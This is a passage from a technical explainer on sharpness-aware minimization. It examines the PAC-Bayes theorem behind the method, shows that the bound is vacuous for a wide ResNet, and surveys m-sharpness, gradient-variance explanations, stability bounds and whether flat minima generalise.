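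Only the second step can fail because of an unlucky draw of the training set, and that step doesn't involve Q. When it holds, the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, including one centred on weights that training chose, so the theorem applies to trained networks.

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012 when the divergence is zero and 0.1 when it is 1,000. When the divergence is 100,000, the margin is 1, which makes the bound useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

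### The proof

**Two Gaussians.** Foret and colleagues take Q to be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ for each weight. Drawing from Q means adding random noise to w. Their prior P is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation s. The divergence between the two is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (kσ² + ‖w‖²)/s² − k + k ln(s²/σ²) ]

If s is too small, the prior makes w very unlikely. If s is too large, the prior spreads its probability thinly over a huge region. The best compromise is s² = σ² + ‖w‖²/k, and the divergence is then

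½ k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²))

which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

**A list of prior widths.** That choice of s isn't allowed, because it depends on w and therefore on the training data. The way round this is to write down a list of widths in advance:

s² = c e^((1−j)/k), for j = 1, 2, 3, …

For each width on the list, McAllester's inequality fails with probability at most δ_j. If the δ_j add up to δ, the probability that any of the inequalities fails is at most δ (the union bound). Foret and colleagues set δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²), which sums to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. They can therefore choose the width on the list that suits w after training.

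This freedom loosens the bound very little. Neighbouring values of s² differ by a factor of e^(1/k), so rounding up to the next one adds at most ½ to the divergence. Replacing δ by δ_j adds at most 2 ln(6n + 3k). For a network with 36.5 million weights and 50,000 examples, that is about 37, while the divergence can be in the millions.

The list also needs a largest width, c. If ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1), the complexity term is above 1, and the theorem holds because no loss exceeds 1. The proof only has to cover shorter weight vectors, so c can be finite.

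**Noise that stays inside the ball.** So far we have, up to small terms,

E[L_pop(w + ε)] ≤ E[L(w + ε)] + √( ¼ k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) / (n − 1) )

where both averages are over the noise ε. There is no worst perturbation here, only the average-direction kind of sharpness. To bring in the radius ρ, the proof needs to know how long the noise vector is.

Its squared length divided by σ² is a sum of k squared standard Gaussians, which has a chi-square distribution with mean k. A sum of so many independent terms rarely strays far from its mean. An inequality by Laurent and Massart implies that, with probability at least 1 − 1/√n,

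‖ε‖ ≤ σ(√k + √(ln n))

Setting σ = ρ/(√k + √(ln n)) makes the right side equal to ρ. The noise on each weight is therefore about ρ/√k, or about 0.000008 with 36.5 million weights and ρ = 0.05.

**From the average to the maximum.** When the noise falls inside the ball, the training loss is at most the worst loss in the ball. When it falls outside, which happens with probability at most 1/√n, the loss is at most 1. So

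E[L(w + ε)] ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + 1/√n

This step makes the bound much looser. Near a minimum, noise raises the loss on average by only about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, measured a trace of about 13,200 for a ResNet-34 that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with SGD. With that trace and a σ of 0.000008, noise would raise the loss by less than 0.000001. The worst perturbation would raise it by 0.03 if λ_max were 24, the value for the wide ResNet trained without SAM.

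Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference*, point out that the maximum appears only in this last part of the proof. The same argument gives a stronger guarantee for the average loss under random noise. If the theorem explained SAM's gains, random perturbations should therefore do about as well or better.

The left side of the inequality is still the population loss of a network with noisy weights. PAC-Bayes bounds generally have this limitation. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) explains that they cover the average test error of a collection of networks, while users usually care about one. Foret and colleagues bound the loss of a single network by assuming that adding noise to its weights w doesn't lower the population loss.

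The last step simplifies the bound by doubling the square root to absorb the separate 1/√n term, which turns the ¼ under the root into 1. The preceding line of the proof therefore gives a bound almost twice as tight as the theorem's.

### Conditions and misprints

The theorem's statement includes the condition about noise but omits a limit on the loss that the proof needs. The paper allows any non-negative loss, but McAllester's inequality and two later steps require a loss of at most 1. The error rate meets this limit because each example counts as 0 or 1. The cross-entropy loss that SAM minimises in practice has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

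The proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, so Luo and colleagues are slightly too strict when they describe the theorem as covering only the error rate. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) state their extension of the theorem for such losses and note that any other finite maximum would also work.

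The noise condition is reasonable, but it can't be checked from the training data because it involves the population loss. Foret and colleagues expect it to hold for the final weights, but not for arbitrary ones. It fails where the population loss curves downwards on balance, because adding noise to the weights there would lower the loss on average.

Two misprints can confuse a reader who follows the proof line by line:

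- The appendix writes the divergence as KL(P‖Q), but the formula beside it is for KL(Q‖P), which is the one that McAllester's inequality needs. The order matters. When ‖w‖ = ρ, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.35k, and with the same two Gaussians KL(P‖Q) is about 0.65k.
- The noise condition gives the scale of the noise on each weight as ρ, and the proof starts out the same way. The chi-square step needs about ρ/√k instead. With 36.5 million weights, noise of 0.05 on each one would have a total length of about 300, or 6,000 times the radius.

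Neither misprint affects the result.

### The value for a wide ResNet

The WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. Its three main groups of layers contain 1.6, 7.0 and 27.9 million weights, so k is about 36.5 million. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have n = 50,000 training images, or about 730 weights per image. The next table gives the complexity term for δ = 0.05. The middle column shows what the root-mean-square weight would be at ρ = 0.05, the radius Foret and colleagues chose for this network on CIFAR-10.

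| ‖w‖/ρ | Typical size of a weight | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 0.0000003 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.000008 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 100 |

The complexity term drops below 1 only if the whole weight vector is shorter than about 0.037ρ. For comparison, the usual random initialisation gives individual weights in this network's widest layers a typical size of about 0.02. At the bottom row's ratio, bringing the term down to 1 would take about 500 million training images.

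*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls such a bound vacuous, the standard term, because it provides no information. Using the tighter line from the proof would halve the figures, but the bound would still be vacuous. The proof sets aside every weight vector longer than ρ√(e^(4n/k) − 1) as a trivial case. For this network that length is 0.074ρ, so the trivial case includes every network that anyone would train.

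No choice of ρ makes the bound informative. The complexity term falls below 1 only if ρ is at least 27‖w‖, but a ball of radius 2‖w‖ already contains the network with the sign of every last-layer weight flipped. That network gives its lowest score to the class that the original scored highest, so if the original classifies every training image correctly, the flipped one gets them all wrong, and the worst training error in the ball is 100%. If ρ is below 2‖w‖, the complexity term is above 12, and otherwise the worst training error is 100%. The same argument applies to any network with this kind of last layer that fits its training set and has more than about four and a half weights per example.

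A bound can be much too large and still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether sharpness and complexity together give the correct ranking.

### From the theorem to the objective

Foret and colleagues replace the complexity term with the weight penalty λ‖w‖² in the SAM objective because the exact form of h depends heavily on the details of the proof. Both expressions increase with ‖w‖, but at very different rates. If a typical weight in the wide ResNet has size 0.01, then ‖w‖ is about 60 and the complexity term is about 102. Doubling every weight then raises the complexity term by 5% and quadruples λ‖w‖².

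Training couldn't have used the original complexity term. At w = 0, that term is only about 0.06, so the bound is at most 1.06, compared with more than 22 for any network with ‖w‖ ≥ ρ. Minimising the bound would therefore produce a network with weights close to zero, which makes no useful predictions. The penalty λ‖w‖² avoids this because the user can make λ small, though the theorem doesn't determine its value.

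Replacing the complexity term with λ‖w‖² also removes the theorem's guidance on ρ. In the bound, a larger radius raises the worst training loss but lowers the complexity term. Going from ρ = 0.05 to 0.1 in the example lowers the complexity term by about 5, more than the worst loss could rise, so minimising the bound would always lead to a much larger radius. After the replacement, only the worst loss depends on ρ, and it is lowest at ρ = 0, so users have to choose the radius on held-out data.

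The bound also doesn't cover SAM's one-step approximation, because the loss at the approximate perturbation may be lower than the true maximum in the theorem. The bound still holds when each mini-batch has its own worst perturbation, because the average of those worst losses is never below that maximum.

The theorem therefore motivates the objective, but lowering the objective doesn't lower a valid bound on the test error of a real network.

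### Later bounds for similar objectives

Several later papers change the noise, the measure of flatness or the divergence. Where they give enough detail to check, their bounds are still vacuous for the wide ResNet with noise of the size that SAM's radius implies.

Ujváry and colleagues let the noise have a different size for each weight and adjust those sizes during training. Their bound limits the population loss of the noisy network, so it doesn't need the assumption that noise can't help. Its complexity term is

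√( O(k + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

where O(·) hides a constant factor. With 730 weights per image, this is 27 times the square root of that constant, so the constant would have to be below about 0.0014. The proof makes that unlikely. Instead of a list of widths for one Gaussian, it covers the whole space of possible weights with a collection of Gaussians, and the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to k.

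Luo and colleagues put the steepest curvature directly into the bound. For a loss of at most 1, and leaving out small terms, they prove that

L_pop(w) ≤ L(w) + ½kσ²λ_max + Ck³σ³/6 + (1/(2√n)) √( k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) )

where C is an upper limit on the loss's third derivatives. They also assume that noise doesn't lower the population loss. If σ = ρ/√k, the curvature term is ½ρ²λ_max, the familiar rise in loss near a minimum. But the last term is still about 11 when ‖w‖ = ρ, and the third-derivative term is about 4.6 million times C for the wide ResNet. They conclude from the theorem that lowering λ_max is crucial for generalisation. The theorem is weak support for that, because λ_max has so little influence on the size of the bound.

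The bound by Zhang, Li and Ju removes k from the main term. It applies to fine-tuning, so they centre the prior on the pretrained weights instead of zero. For a loss of at most 1, their bound is roughly

L_pop(w) ≤ L(w) + √(αr²/n)

r is the largest distance that fine-tuning may move the weights, and α is the largest Hessian trace for any single example at any weights within that distance. The formula comes from choosing the best noise level σ. Increasing σ raises the loss by an amount proportional to σ²α but lowers the divergence, which is proportional to r²/σ². The two effects balance when σ² is about r/√(αn), and k cancels out.

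They call this bound non-vacuous because it is on the same scale as the gaps they observed. That is a looser standard than a complete bound below 1, since the formula leaves out remainder terms, one of which grows with √k before they choose σ. With their measured trace of 13,200 and 45,000 training images, the main term stays below 1 only if fine-tuning moves the weights by less than about 1.8. SAM lowered the trace to about 9,200, which raises the limit to 2.2, so in this bound, at least, a flatter solution gives a visibly better guarantee. The true limits are smaller, because α is a maximum over examples and weights, while these traces are averages over the training set.

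Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, measure flatness by the squared length of the gradient for single examples, averaged over the posterior. With one convenient choice of settings, their main result is

E_Q[L_pop] ≤ 2E_Q[L] + 2C(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n + (c/C) × (average squared gradient)

For Gaussian noise of equal variance on every weight, c is σ². The constant C links the average squared loss to the average loss, and it is at most 1 if the loss is at most 1. If the posterior lies in a flat region where the gradients almost vanish, the gap shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

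k doesn't appear in the formula, but the divergence still depends on it. With the two Gaussians from SAM's proof and ‖w‖ = ρ, the divergence is about 12.6 million. This makes the middle term about 500 × C, so C would have to be below 0.002 for that term to be below 1.

The average squared gradient in that result is over unseen data, so it can't be computed. A second theorem by Haddouche and colleagues uses the gradients on the training examples instead, but it needs more assumptions about how smooth the loss is. In experiments on the handwritten digits of MNIST, they estimate that C is below 1, but they don't evaluate the whole bound. They also show that gradient lengths can control the divergence when Q is a Gibbs distribution, which gives weights with lower training loss a higher probability. SAM returns a single set of weights rather than sampling from such a distribution.

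Schapiro and Zhao extend the theorem to test data from a different source than the training data. When the data changes gradually, their bound is asymptotically no better than an earlier one for ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own predicted labels. But SAM beat Adam by 0.8 points on average in their experiments on gradual change, so they see a gap between SAM's theory and its results.

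*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a bound without needing the trained weights. It assumes an idealised learner that minimises loss, sharpness and weight norm together. This learner must do at least as well on these quantities, taken together, as any solution constructed by hand, so the perturbed loss and norm of the constructed solution give a bound for the learned one. How much this implies for a real transformer depends on how closely its training resembles the idealised learner.

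Bounds based on flatness have limits. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows, for a family of simple networks, that a guarantee covering every minimum with a trace below some cut-off becomes vacuous if the cut-off is too high. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a smooth convex problem in which some flat minima generalise well and others overfit, so flatness alone can't guarantee a low population loss in that setting.

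### Bounds below 1

The proof of SAM's theorem follows work by Dziugaite and Roy, whose *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. They centred the prior on the random initial weights and used SGD to minimise the bound itself, adjusting the noise on each weight. Their bounds were several times the test error of about 0.03, but still informative. For a network trained on random labels the bound was vacuous, as it should be. Older bounds that ignore the data were too large by several orders of magnitude.

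These results concern networks with random noise in their weights, where the noise was optimised to make the bound small. SAM's theorem instead sets the noise scale from ρ, which makes the noise very small and the divergence very large.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained bounds for larger networks by compressing them. If a trained network still works after compression to a short description, the divergence term in the bound is small under a prior that favours short descriptions. The bound then applies to the compressed network, not the original.

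*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) reports bounds between 0.35 and 0.83 on the error rate for eight image datasets, using a large pretrained vision transformer. Model merging combines the weights of existing networks, so the new data is needed only to choose how to mix them. This avoids the problem that makes SAM's theorem vacuous, which is that 36.5 million separate weights are fitted to only 50,000 images.

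## Does the bound explain why the method works?

The bound doesn't explain SAM's gains. It applies most directly to random perturbations, which help little. It also covers a single worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, which doesn't help much either. Nearly all of the benefit comes from computing a separate perturbation for each small group of examples, and the theorem doesn't justify this.

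### The guarantee gets looser as the results get better

Andriushchenko and Flammarion made this objection in 2022. The proof's last step, from random noise to the worst nearby loss, only loosens the bound. The same move can go one step further, to a separate worst loss for each mini-batch. Apart from a small correction, this gives a chain:

average loss under random noise ≤ worst loss on the whole training set ≤ average of each mini-batch's own worst loss

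Adding the complexity term to any of the three gives a valid bound on the population loss. The bound is tightest for random noise and loosest for separate mini-batch perturbations. If a tighter bound meant better performance, training with random perturbations should work best and ordinary SAM worst.

To check, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128. They compared four methods: no perturbation, a random perturbation at each step, n-SAM (one perturbation for the whole training set), and ordinary SAM, which computes the perturbation from the same 128 examples as the update. Random perturbations gave a marginal improvement, and only ordinary SAM lowered the test error substantially.

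n-SAM might have failed in this test because of noise in its perturbation. The researchers computed the perturbation from a different batch of 128 examples instead of the whole training set, which gives a very noisy estimate of the full gradient.

Later experiments with the full gradient rule out the bound as the explanation. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Luo et al., 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 reached 78.15% test accuracy with n-SAM, which computes the perturbation from the full gradient, and 78.90% with ordinary SAM. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Li et al., 2024) reports that perturbing the weights along the full gradient did worse than plain SGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of pet photographs.

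### How much do random perturbations help?

Most of the evidence agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion, including the earlier tests by Foret and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues.

The exception is an experiment by Tiwary and Aananth. They replaced SAM's perturbation with a random one of the same length, 0.05, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs:

| Dataset | SGD | Random perturbation | SAM |
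|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

At face value, a random direction gives about half of SAM's gain. But only the random-direction figures, in the middle column, come from their own runs. They copied the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues, who used different code and split each batch across eight processors. Their own SAM run on CIFAR-10 matched the copied figure of 97.3%, which suggests that the two set-ups are similar, but they ran no SGD baseline.

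The size of the effect is also hard to believe. By the estimate in the previous section, random noise of this length raises the loss of a large network by less than a millionth. The gradient at the perturbed point should then be almost the same as at the original weights, so the method should behave almost exactly like SGD. A difference in the training code seems more likely to me than a real gain, and an SGD run in the same code would show which it is.

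### A loose bound can still suggest a good method

A defender of the theorem could reply that an algorithm can be designed without a tight bound. Foret and colleagues presented the theorem as motivation for an objective that led to a successful method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion partly agree, since tight bounds don't exist for ordinary training either. They ask only that the bounds rank the three methods correctly.

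Even that test is less decisive than it seems, because the chain of inequalities compares three expressions at the same weights, while the three methods end at different weights. The theorem holds for any weights, however they were found, so a fair comparison would evaluate the tightest bound at each final network. For a wide ResNet, the complexity term is around 100 while the losses are below 1, so the comparison would mostly reflect the length of the weight vector. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict which method performs best, and the experiments don't contradict it.

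Foret and colleagues derived n-SAM from the theorem, but they ran a different method because it needed less computation. The difference between the two methods turned out to produce the gain in generalisation. The theorem was therefore a source of ideas, but it doesn't explain why the method works.

### What m-sharpness measures

Foret and colleagues noticed the difference themselves and gave it a name. Split the training set into groups of m examples, and let L_S be the average loss on group S. The m-sharpness is

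average over groups S of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w) ]

Setting m = n gives the sharpness in the theorem. SAM is called m-SAM when it computes each perturbation from a group of m examples, so ordinary SAM on one processor is m-SAM with m equal to the batch size.

Sharpness can be zero for the whole training set but positive for m = 1. Suppose there is one weight x and two training examples, with losses 1 + x and 1 − x near x = 0. The opposite slopes cancel in the average loss, which is 1 there, so the sharpness for the whole training set is zero. But each example's own loss can rise by ρ, so the sharpness for m = 1 is ρ.

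Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a range of values of m, and smaller values tended to give lower test error. They also measured how well m-sharpness predicts the generalisation gap, using two sets of trained networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. The prediction improved as m fell. The theorem uses m = n, so its measure predicted the gap less well than m-sharpness with small m, which the theorem doesn't mention.

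In practice, small groups often need no extra work. Large training runs split each batch across several accelerators. Each one computes a perturbation and a gradient from its own share, and the system then averages the gradients. Foret and colleagues split CIFAR batches of 256 across eight accelerators, so the group size m was 32. On ImageNet, they split batches of 4,096 across 32 cores, so m was 128. Computing one shared perturbation would take more work, because the accelerators would have to exchange gradients an extra time in each step.

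This also complicates comparisons between papers. Running the same code with the same batch of 256 on one processor gives m = 256 and probably a smaller gain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with large batches and m equal to the batch size, SAM's improvement shrank to about 0.2 points.

Going below one processor's share is expensive, because the processor must handle the groups one after another. Luo and colleagues measured both the gain and the time for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128:

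| Examples per perturbation | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 78.15% | not given |
| 128 | 78.90% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 26.4 |
| 32 | 80.02% | 49.9 |
| 16 | 80.47% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 175.5 |

SGD reached 78.91% with twice as many epochs, so ordinary SAM had no advantage here for the same amount of computation. The whole gain came from smaller groups, and at m = 8 training took 13 times as long. The paper lists a single radius for CIFAR-100, so the trend could be partly due to how well that radius suits each group size.

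### Two explanations that failed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion first asked whether small groups help because they make the maximisation more accurate. One ascent step does tend to capture more of the sharpness when the group size m is small. But if that explained the benefit, ten steps with m = 256 should do about as well as one step with m = 4, and they didn't.

Their other candidate explanation was batch normalisation. Smaller groups make its estimates of the mean and variance noisier, which is known to reduce overfitting. They replaced it with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately. With batches of 256, m = 4 still improved test error significantly on both CIFAR datasets, so the effect doesn't depend on batch normalisation.

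### The path to the solution

They then proposed that small groups change which solution training reaches among those that fit the data equally well, and proved it for a toy model called a diagonal linear network. The model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, but writes each coefficient as a difference of two squares:

β = u² − v²

The task is regression with far more coefficients than examples, where only a few of the true coefficients are non-zero. Both u and v start at a small value α. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent with tiny steps finds coefficients with a small sum of squares when α is large, and a small sum of absolute values when α is small. The small-α solution suits this task better because it has few large coefficients.

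SAM acts as if α were smaller. Let c be twice the slope of the loss with respect to one coefficient β. The slopes for the two weights are then cu and −cv. An ascent step without the division by ‖g‖ moves them to u(1 + ρc) and v(1 − ρc). To first order in ρ, and ignoring the change in c, the weights then move at the rates

u: −cu − ρc²u  v: cv − ρc²v

Ordinary training pushes u and v in opposite directions. SAM's extra term contains c², which is never negative, so it shrinks both. SAM ends at the solution that ordinary training would have found from a smaller starting value.

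Group size affects the extra term through c². With one perturbation for the whole training set (n-SAM), the term contains the square of the average c. With a perturbation for each example (1-SAM), it contains the average of the squares, which is at least as large. If two examples give c = 3 and c = −1, the square of the average is 1 and the average of the squares is 5. By an informal estimate, the shrinking effect is typically about n times stronger for 1-SAM than for n-SAM.

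In a simulation with 20 examples and 30 coefficients, three of them non-zero, 1-SAM generalised better than both n-SAM and ordinary training. In full-batch versions, n-SAM still generalised much worse than 1-SAM, even with the best radius for each method. All the methods reached zero training loss, where every example's gradient is zero and so SAM's perturbation is zero too. The perturbation cannot distinguish between these solutions, so the difference in generalisation must come from the path training took to reach them.

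The proof covers a model chosen so that sparse solutions are correct, with tiny learning rates and no normalisation. In this model, the total shrinkage is proportional to ρ times the loss summed over training, so SAM should matter most early on, when the loss is high, and switching to SGD later should preserve the effect. This prediction failed when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with SAM and then switched to SGD. If they switched at any point in the first 70% of training, the network did no better than one trained with SGD throughout.

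SAM does seem to produce simpler networks in a related sense. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, counted how many directions account for 99% of the variation in a layer's activations. In a layer halfway through a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the count was 412 with standard training and 346 with SAM.

This simplicity is probably a side effect, though. The number of directions kept falling as ρ increased, while test error fell and then rose again. When the researchers forced networks to use fewer directions without SAM, generalisation didn't improve.

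### A penalty on disagreement between examples

Luo and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to any smooth network. For a group of m examples with gradient g_S and Hessian H_S, the gradient at the ascent point, again without normalisation, is approximately g_S + ρH_S g_S. This is the gradient of the group's loss plus (ρ/2)‖g_S‖². Averaging over groups gives the function that m-SAM approximately descends:

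L(w) + (ρ/2)‖g‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(V)

V is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. Its trace is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the overall gradient g, so it measures how much the gradients differ between examples. Two examples with gradients 3 and −1 have an average gradient of 1 and a variance of 4, so their average squared gradient is 1² + 4 = 5. The numbers and algebra are the same as for the diagonal network.

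The last term grows as m falls, and n-SAM lacks it because its perturbation contains no noise from the current batch that could correlate with the noise in the second gradient. The term also vanishes on average when the perturbation comes from a different batch, because the noise in two independent batches is uncorrelated. This explains why using a different batch for the perturbation removes SAM's benefit, and why doing so was a reasonable stand-in for n-SAM.

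With the usual normalisation, the penalty is ρ times the average length of a group's gradient. This has no simple formula, but it lies between

ρ‖g‖ and ρ√(‖g‖² + tr(V)/m)

Luo and colleagues prove that it increases as m falls if the gradients follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution.

The noise part can be much larger than the rest. At the end of training, the measured trace was 572 with SGD and 198 with SAM. If the trace is 198 and the full gradient is close to zero, the upper limit on the penalty at ρ = 0.1 is about 0.12 for m = 128 and 0.50 for m = 8, while n-SAM's penalty is close to zero.

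This partly restores the bound as an explanation. Near a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, V is approximately equal to the Hessian, so penalising the trace of V also penalises the trace of the Hessian. That trace determines average-direction sharpness, which is the kind the theorem uses. But in a network with 10 million weights and a trace of 198, random noise of length 0.1 raises the loss by only about 0.0000001, roughly a millionth of the 0.12 above. SAM may therefore reduce the quantity in the proof, but through the noise in small batches, which the proof doesn't include.

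Luo and colleagues tested the account by starting networks at a bad minimum that SGD has trouble leaving at a low learning rate. With smaller m, the variance of the gradients fell faster and test accuracy recovered sooner. They also built a method that gives examples with larger gradients more weight in the perturbation, which should strengthen the penalty without splitting the batch. It raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.90% to 79.31%, about the same as m = 64, and took 12% more time than SAM.

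The theory is an approximation for small learning rates and radii, so it can't be used to determine how much of the gain comes from the variance penalty. In the experiments, variance and test error both fall as m falls, as the theory predicts, but a third factor could cause both decreases.

### Which part of the perturbation helps?

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by splitting the mini-batch gradient into a part along the full gradient and a remainder, the noise specific to that batch, and perturbing the weights along one part at a time. Perturbing along the full-gradient part gave no benefit and often made results worse. Perturbing along the noise alone matched ordinary SAM and then beat it.

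The variance formula predicts this pattern. Perturbing along the full gradient penalises ‖g‖² but not tr(V), while perturbing along the noise penalises tr(V) but not ‖g‖².

In a further experiment, they kept the update batch at 128 examples but computed the perturbation from a larger batch that contained it, up to 1,280 examples. Test accuracy fell gradually as the perturbation batch grew. Without normalisation, the algebra gives a variance penalty of (ρ/2M) tr(V) for a perturbation batch of M examples, which shrinks tenfold over that range.

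The same calculation gives the same penalty when the perturbation is computed from only part of the update batch. The smaller sample is noisier but overlaps with less of the update, and these two effects cancel. This fits the earlier report that computing the perturbation from a fifth of the batch works as well as using all of it.

Li and colleagues explain their results differently. A perturbation along the full gradient raises the loss on the whole dataset, but the update that follows lowers the loss on only one batch, and they suggest that this mismatch causes the harm. Their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the variance account, since both predict that the full-gradient part is useless.

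The split depends on projecting the batch gradient g_B onto the full gradient g. That projection is cos θ × (‖g_B‖/‖g‖) × g, where θ is the angle between them, but the paper's formula leaves out the ratio of lengths. If the full gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 3 at right angles to it, the formula removes only about a third of the full gradient. If the code follows the formula, the "noise" perturbation still contained some of the full gradient, though it was mostly noise.

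Friendly SAM avoids computing the full gradient by keeping a running average of recent mini-batch gradients and subtracting a multiple of it from the current one. The Friendly SAM paper reports better accuracy than SAM and less sensitivity to ρ.

### Generalisation arguments without the PAC-Bayes bound

Some theorists have tried to explain SAM's test performance in other ways. Luo and colleagues point to bounds based on mutual information, which measures how much the final weights reveal about the training examples. One term in these bounds depends on the covariance of the gradients along the whole path of training, so a method that keeps the covariance small should generalise better. This argument links the variance penalty directly to test error, but only qualitatively.

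*Stabilizing Sharpness-Aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses algorithmic stability to bound the generalisation gap. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if changing one training example changes the expected loss on any new example by at most ε. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most ε. Unlike the PAC-Bayes theorem, this approach analyses SAM's one-step update, although Tan and colleagues drop the division by ‖g‖.

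The argument is easiest to follow when each example's loss is quadratic and strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Let β be the largest curvature, and let G be an upper limit on the length of any example's gradient during training. Each step uses one example:

1. If both runs draw the same example, the distance between their weights shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ημ(1 + ρμ), provided that η ≤ 1/(β(1 + ρβ)).
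2. With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηG to the distance.
3. The two effects balance when the expected distance is 2G/(nμ(1 + ρμ)).
4. The loss changes by at most G times the distance, so the expected gap is at most 2G²/(nμ(1 + ρμ)).

Setting ρ = 0 gives the corresponding result for SGD. SAM's bound is smaller by a factor of 1 + ρμ because its steps bring the two runs together faster. With ρ = 0.05 and μ = 1, the bound is about 5% smaller.

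The condition on the learning rate η is stricter for SAM than for SGD. With β = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the argument holds for SGD at learning rates up to 0.005, but for SAM only up to about 0.00045. Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that SAM's advantage over SGD is theoretically guaranteed only in a limited range of learning rates. Their remedy, Stable SAM, rescales the gradient at the ascent point to the length of the original gradient. On a two-variable function with a saddle point, SAM reached a minimum less often as the learning rate or the radius grew, while Stable SAM succeeded about as often as SGD.

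The assumptions fit neural networks poorly. Overparameterised networks have many directions with almost no curvature, so μ is close to zero. As μ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity and SAM's advantage disappears. A strongly convex training loss also has only one minimum, so any benefit shown for SAM must come from something other than finding a flatter one.

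## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Flatter minima generalise better in some settings, but not as a rule. Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness a hundredfold without changing its predictions. Some sharpness measures are unaffected by this rescaling, but they predict test error poorly across large collections of trained networks. Theorists have also built problems in which some of the flattest solutions fit the training data perfectly but fail on new data.

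### One function, many sharpness values

Take a ReLU network with one hidden unit and two weights, which predicts w₂ × max(w₁x, 0). If the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, the loss for positive w₁ is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss. Both networks predict x for positive inputs and 0 for all other inputs, so they have the same loss on any test set. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum, λ_max, is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, the SAM objective is about 0.0026 at the first point and 0.125 at the second.

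Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the weights of any ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the function it computes. Multiplying one layer's weights by α > 0 and dividing the next layer's by α divides the first layer's entries in the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². If the loss has positive curvature γ along some weight in the first layer, α = 0.01 raises it to 10,000γ. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is at least as large as the curvature along any single weight, so a small enough α makes λ_max as large as we like.

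Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Suppose we shrink the first layer until its weights have norm ρ, and enlarge the next layer so that the network still computes the same function. The ball of radius ρ around the new weights then contains a network whose first layer is zero, so its output doesn't depend on its input. With ten equally common classes, the cross-entropy loss of such a network is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so the minimum counts as very sharp.

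Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the error is nearly constant. This definition fails in the opposite way. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. That strip gets thinner as w₁ grows, but it never ends and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region around every minimum of such networks has infinite volume, so the definition makes all their minima equally flat.

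Flatness depends even on the units chosen for the weights. If software stores a weight w as v, where w = 10v, the curvature with respect to v is 100 times the curvature with respect to w. Flatness is therefore meaningful only for a specified way of representing the function with weights.

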